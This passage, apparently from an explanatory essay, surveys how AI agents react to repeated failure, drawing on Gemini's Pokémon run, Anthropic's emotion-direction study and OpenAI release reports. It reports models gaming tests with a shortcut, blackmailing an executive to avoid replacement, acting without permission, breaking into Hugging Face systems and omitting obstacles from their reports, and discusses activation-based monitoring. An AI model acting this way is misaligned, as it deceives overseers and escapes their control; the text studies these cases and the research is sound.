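According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can also ask the user a question in Codex and continue with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits before making a consequential decision. It waits because the possible loss is large, as in the threshold rule for acting, and does not need to have made a mistake first.

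Users' reports are less reassuring, but also less systematic. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops and declare tasks finished too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Without the full records, nobody outside the company can tell whether a loop began with an error, an unclear request or a fault in the harness.

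### Failure in a long game

Google's 2025 technical report *Gemini 2.5* contains a rare public record of an agent failing at the same thing for hours. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, played *Pokémon Blue*, a game in which the player trains creatures to fight, explores caves and solves puzzles. The harness gave the model a screenshot and data from the game's memory, and turned its decisions into button presses.

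The report describes what it calls "agent panic". When the creatures were low on health, the model repeatedly wrote in its thinking that it had to heal them or escape. Its reasoning seemed to get worse at these times, and for long stretches the model stopped using its route-planning tool. Viewers of the live broadcast learned to recognise the pattern.

The model stopped making a useful check when the stakes rose, which is the opposite of how people behave if they typically check more carefully in danger. But the trigger was low health, which can result from ordinary play as well as from mistakes. Google also describes the decline in reasoning as a qualitative observation and does not compare it with equally difficult passages in which health was high.

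False beliefs led more clearly to repetition. Gemini several times confused the original game with a later remake, in which a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for tea. The original has no tea, and the guard accepts any drink from a vending machine, but Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea. Such beliefs were hard to correct once they were in the model's summaries and lists of goals, because the model relied on these for every later decision. The model sometimes chose to let all its creatures faint, which returns the player to a safe place but takes half their money, instead of trying to walk out.

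Other failures led to better preparation. After losing to Misty, an opponent whose creatures use water attacks, the agent spent more than 24 hours training two creatures that are strong against water, and then won the rematch. A quirk of the harness once trapped the agent on a road, and it tried different ways to escape for four hours before one worked.

The long training before the rematch is the best example in the report of caution after an error. However, the harness may partly explain it, because it had the model maintain a list of goals that included preparation and contingency plans. To separate the effect of the defeat from that of the list, someone would have to replay the game from just after the defeat, with and without the list, and from a matching point after a victory.

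### Failing tests and shortcuts

More experimental evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). For each of 171 emotions, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt it, then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories. This gave a direction in the activations for each emotion, similar to the direction for confidence that Kumaran and colleagues used for steering. Anthropic stresses that such a direction does not show that the model feels anything.

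The researchers then gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete without cheating. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Activity along the "desperate" direction was low during this attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model had noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, so it could use a shortcut that would not work for lists in general. It used the shortcut, the tests passed, and the activity fell.

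An internal signal tracked the failures, but the model then acted incautiously. A cautious model would have reported that the time limit was impossible to meet. The signal subsided when the tests passed, even though the real task remained unsolved, so it seems to have tracked the test results.

Across a set of similar tasks, steering the model by adding activity in the "desperate" direction made cheating more common, and adding activity in the "calm" direction made it less common. This shows that the signal can promote shortcuts, but not how much of the cheating in unsteered runs resulted from the rise after each failure. A model might cheat even without that rise if it has no legitimate solution and the test can be tricked. Activity along the "desperate" direction also rose in a coding session when the model was merely running out of tokens.

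Another direction, "nervous", seems closer to caution. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It did so in 22% of cases. When the researchers reduced activity along the "nervous" direction, blackmail became more common, as though the model had lost some hesitation. However, no earlier mistake prompted that hesitation, and the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

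These emotion signals are unlikely to make a model careful on its next task. Anthropic found that they mostly reflect the passage the model is reading or writing, and are not a lasting record of its state. A reply, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), argues that emotions in people and animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations only adjust its output. On that view, even a strong "desperate" signal would not produce the post-error slowing that psychologists measure.

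Repeated failure led to caution in one case, repetition in some and shortcuts in others. The options open to each agent may explain much of this. Gemini could train for a rematch, but it kept going back for the tea because its notes contained a false claim, and Claude could complete its task only by cheating. This explanation is a guess, because the models, tasks and harnesses all differed.

### Notes that outlast the context

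Between releases, an agent's response to an error can outlast its context if the agent writes it to a memory file, which the harness later returns to it. InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental version of this in Codex. When GPT-6 Astra's context fills up, the agent can keep notes for the next context. Earlier software relied only on a compressed summary. The old contexts also remain searchable.

A note that a command deleted the wrong files, for example, could make an agent more careful, but notes can also preserve mistakes. Gemini's harness replaced the record of play with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns, which is how false beliefs about the game survived for so long. Search may help, because an agent can check a doubtful note against the original record. But the search may also return the failed attempt word for word, and Gumaan's small models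 were likely to copy such attempts.

Google's report describes two further attempts to correct the agent from outside. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's context, criticised its play and tried to point out false beliefs. But the report lists this reviewer as one source of the agent's fixations, perhaps because the reviewer read the same faulty notes. For the second complete run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. This prevented several false beliefs but seems to have also deprived the model of some useful knowledge.

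### Review, withdrawal and retraining

Companies can require caution regardless of what the model has learned from its errors. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on business tasks in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a document too widely or delete data. Unintended outcomes were 89% less frequent than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking for confirmation and adding an automated review further improved both models' results. Companies can also restrict the websites and programs that the agent may use. Such rules apply before the first mistake, and an administrator can tighten them after one without retraining the model.

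Monitoring could limit the extra review to cases with signs of trouble. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in activity along directions such as "desperate" and checking the model's output more closely when they occur. Reading the text alone may not be enough, because steering towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic has not shown how many false alarms such a monitor would raise. As with Theron's inserted doubt, the monitor's value would depend on how often its alarms coincided with real problems.

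Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model acted without users' permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Cross also reports that two OpenAI test models had broken into Hugging Face's systems earlier in the year. In cancelling the release, the company became more cautious after errors, but the model played no part in the decision.

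OpenAI turned the Hugging Face incident into a test, and in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which never overstepped its limits on that test. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had acted beyond its authority. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, left obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Restraint in one release evidently does not guarantee restraint in the next, so developers have to repeat the old tests on every new model.

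Retraining is also slow compared with the pace of work, so a weakness that one user discovers remains in every copy of the model until a new version arrives. In the meantime, added instructions, tighter permissions and compulsory review can compensate for the weakness, but only if someone hears about the error. This is less likely when an agent leaves obstacles out of its reports.
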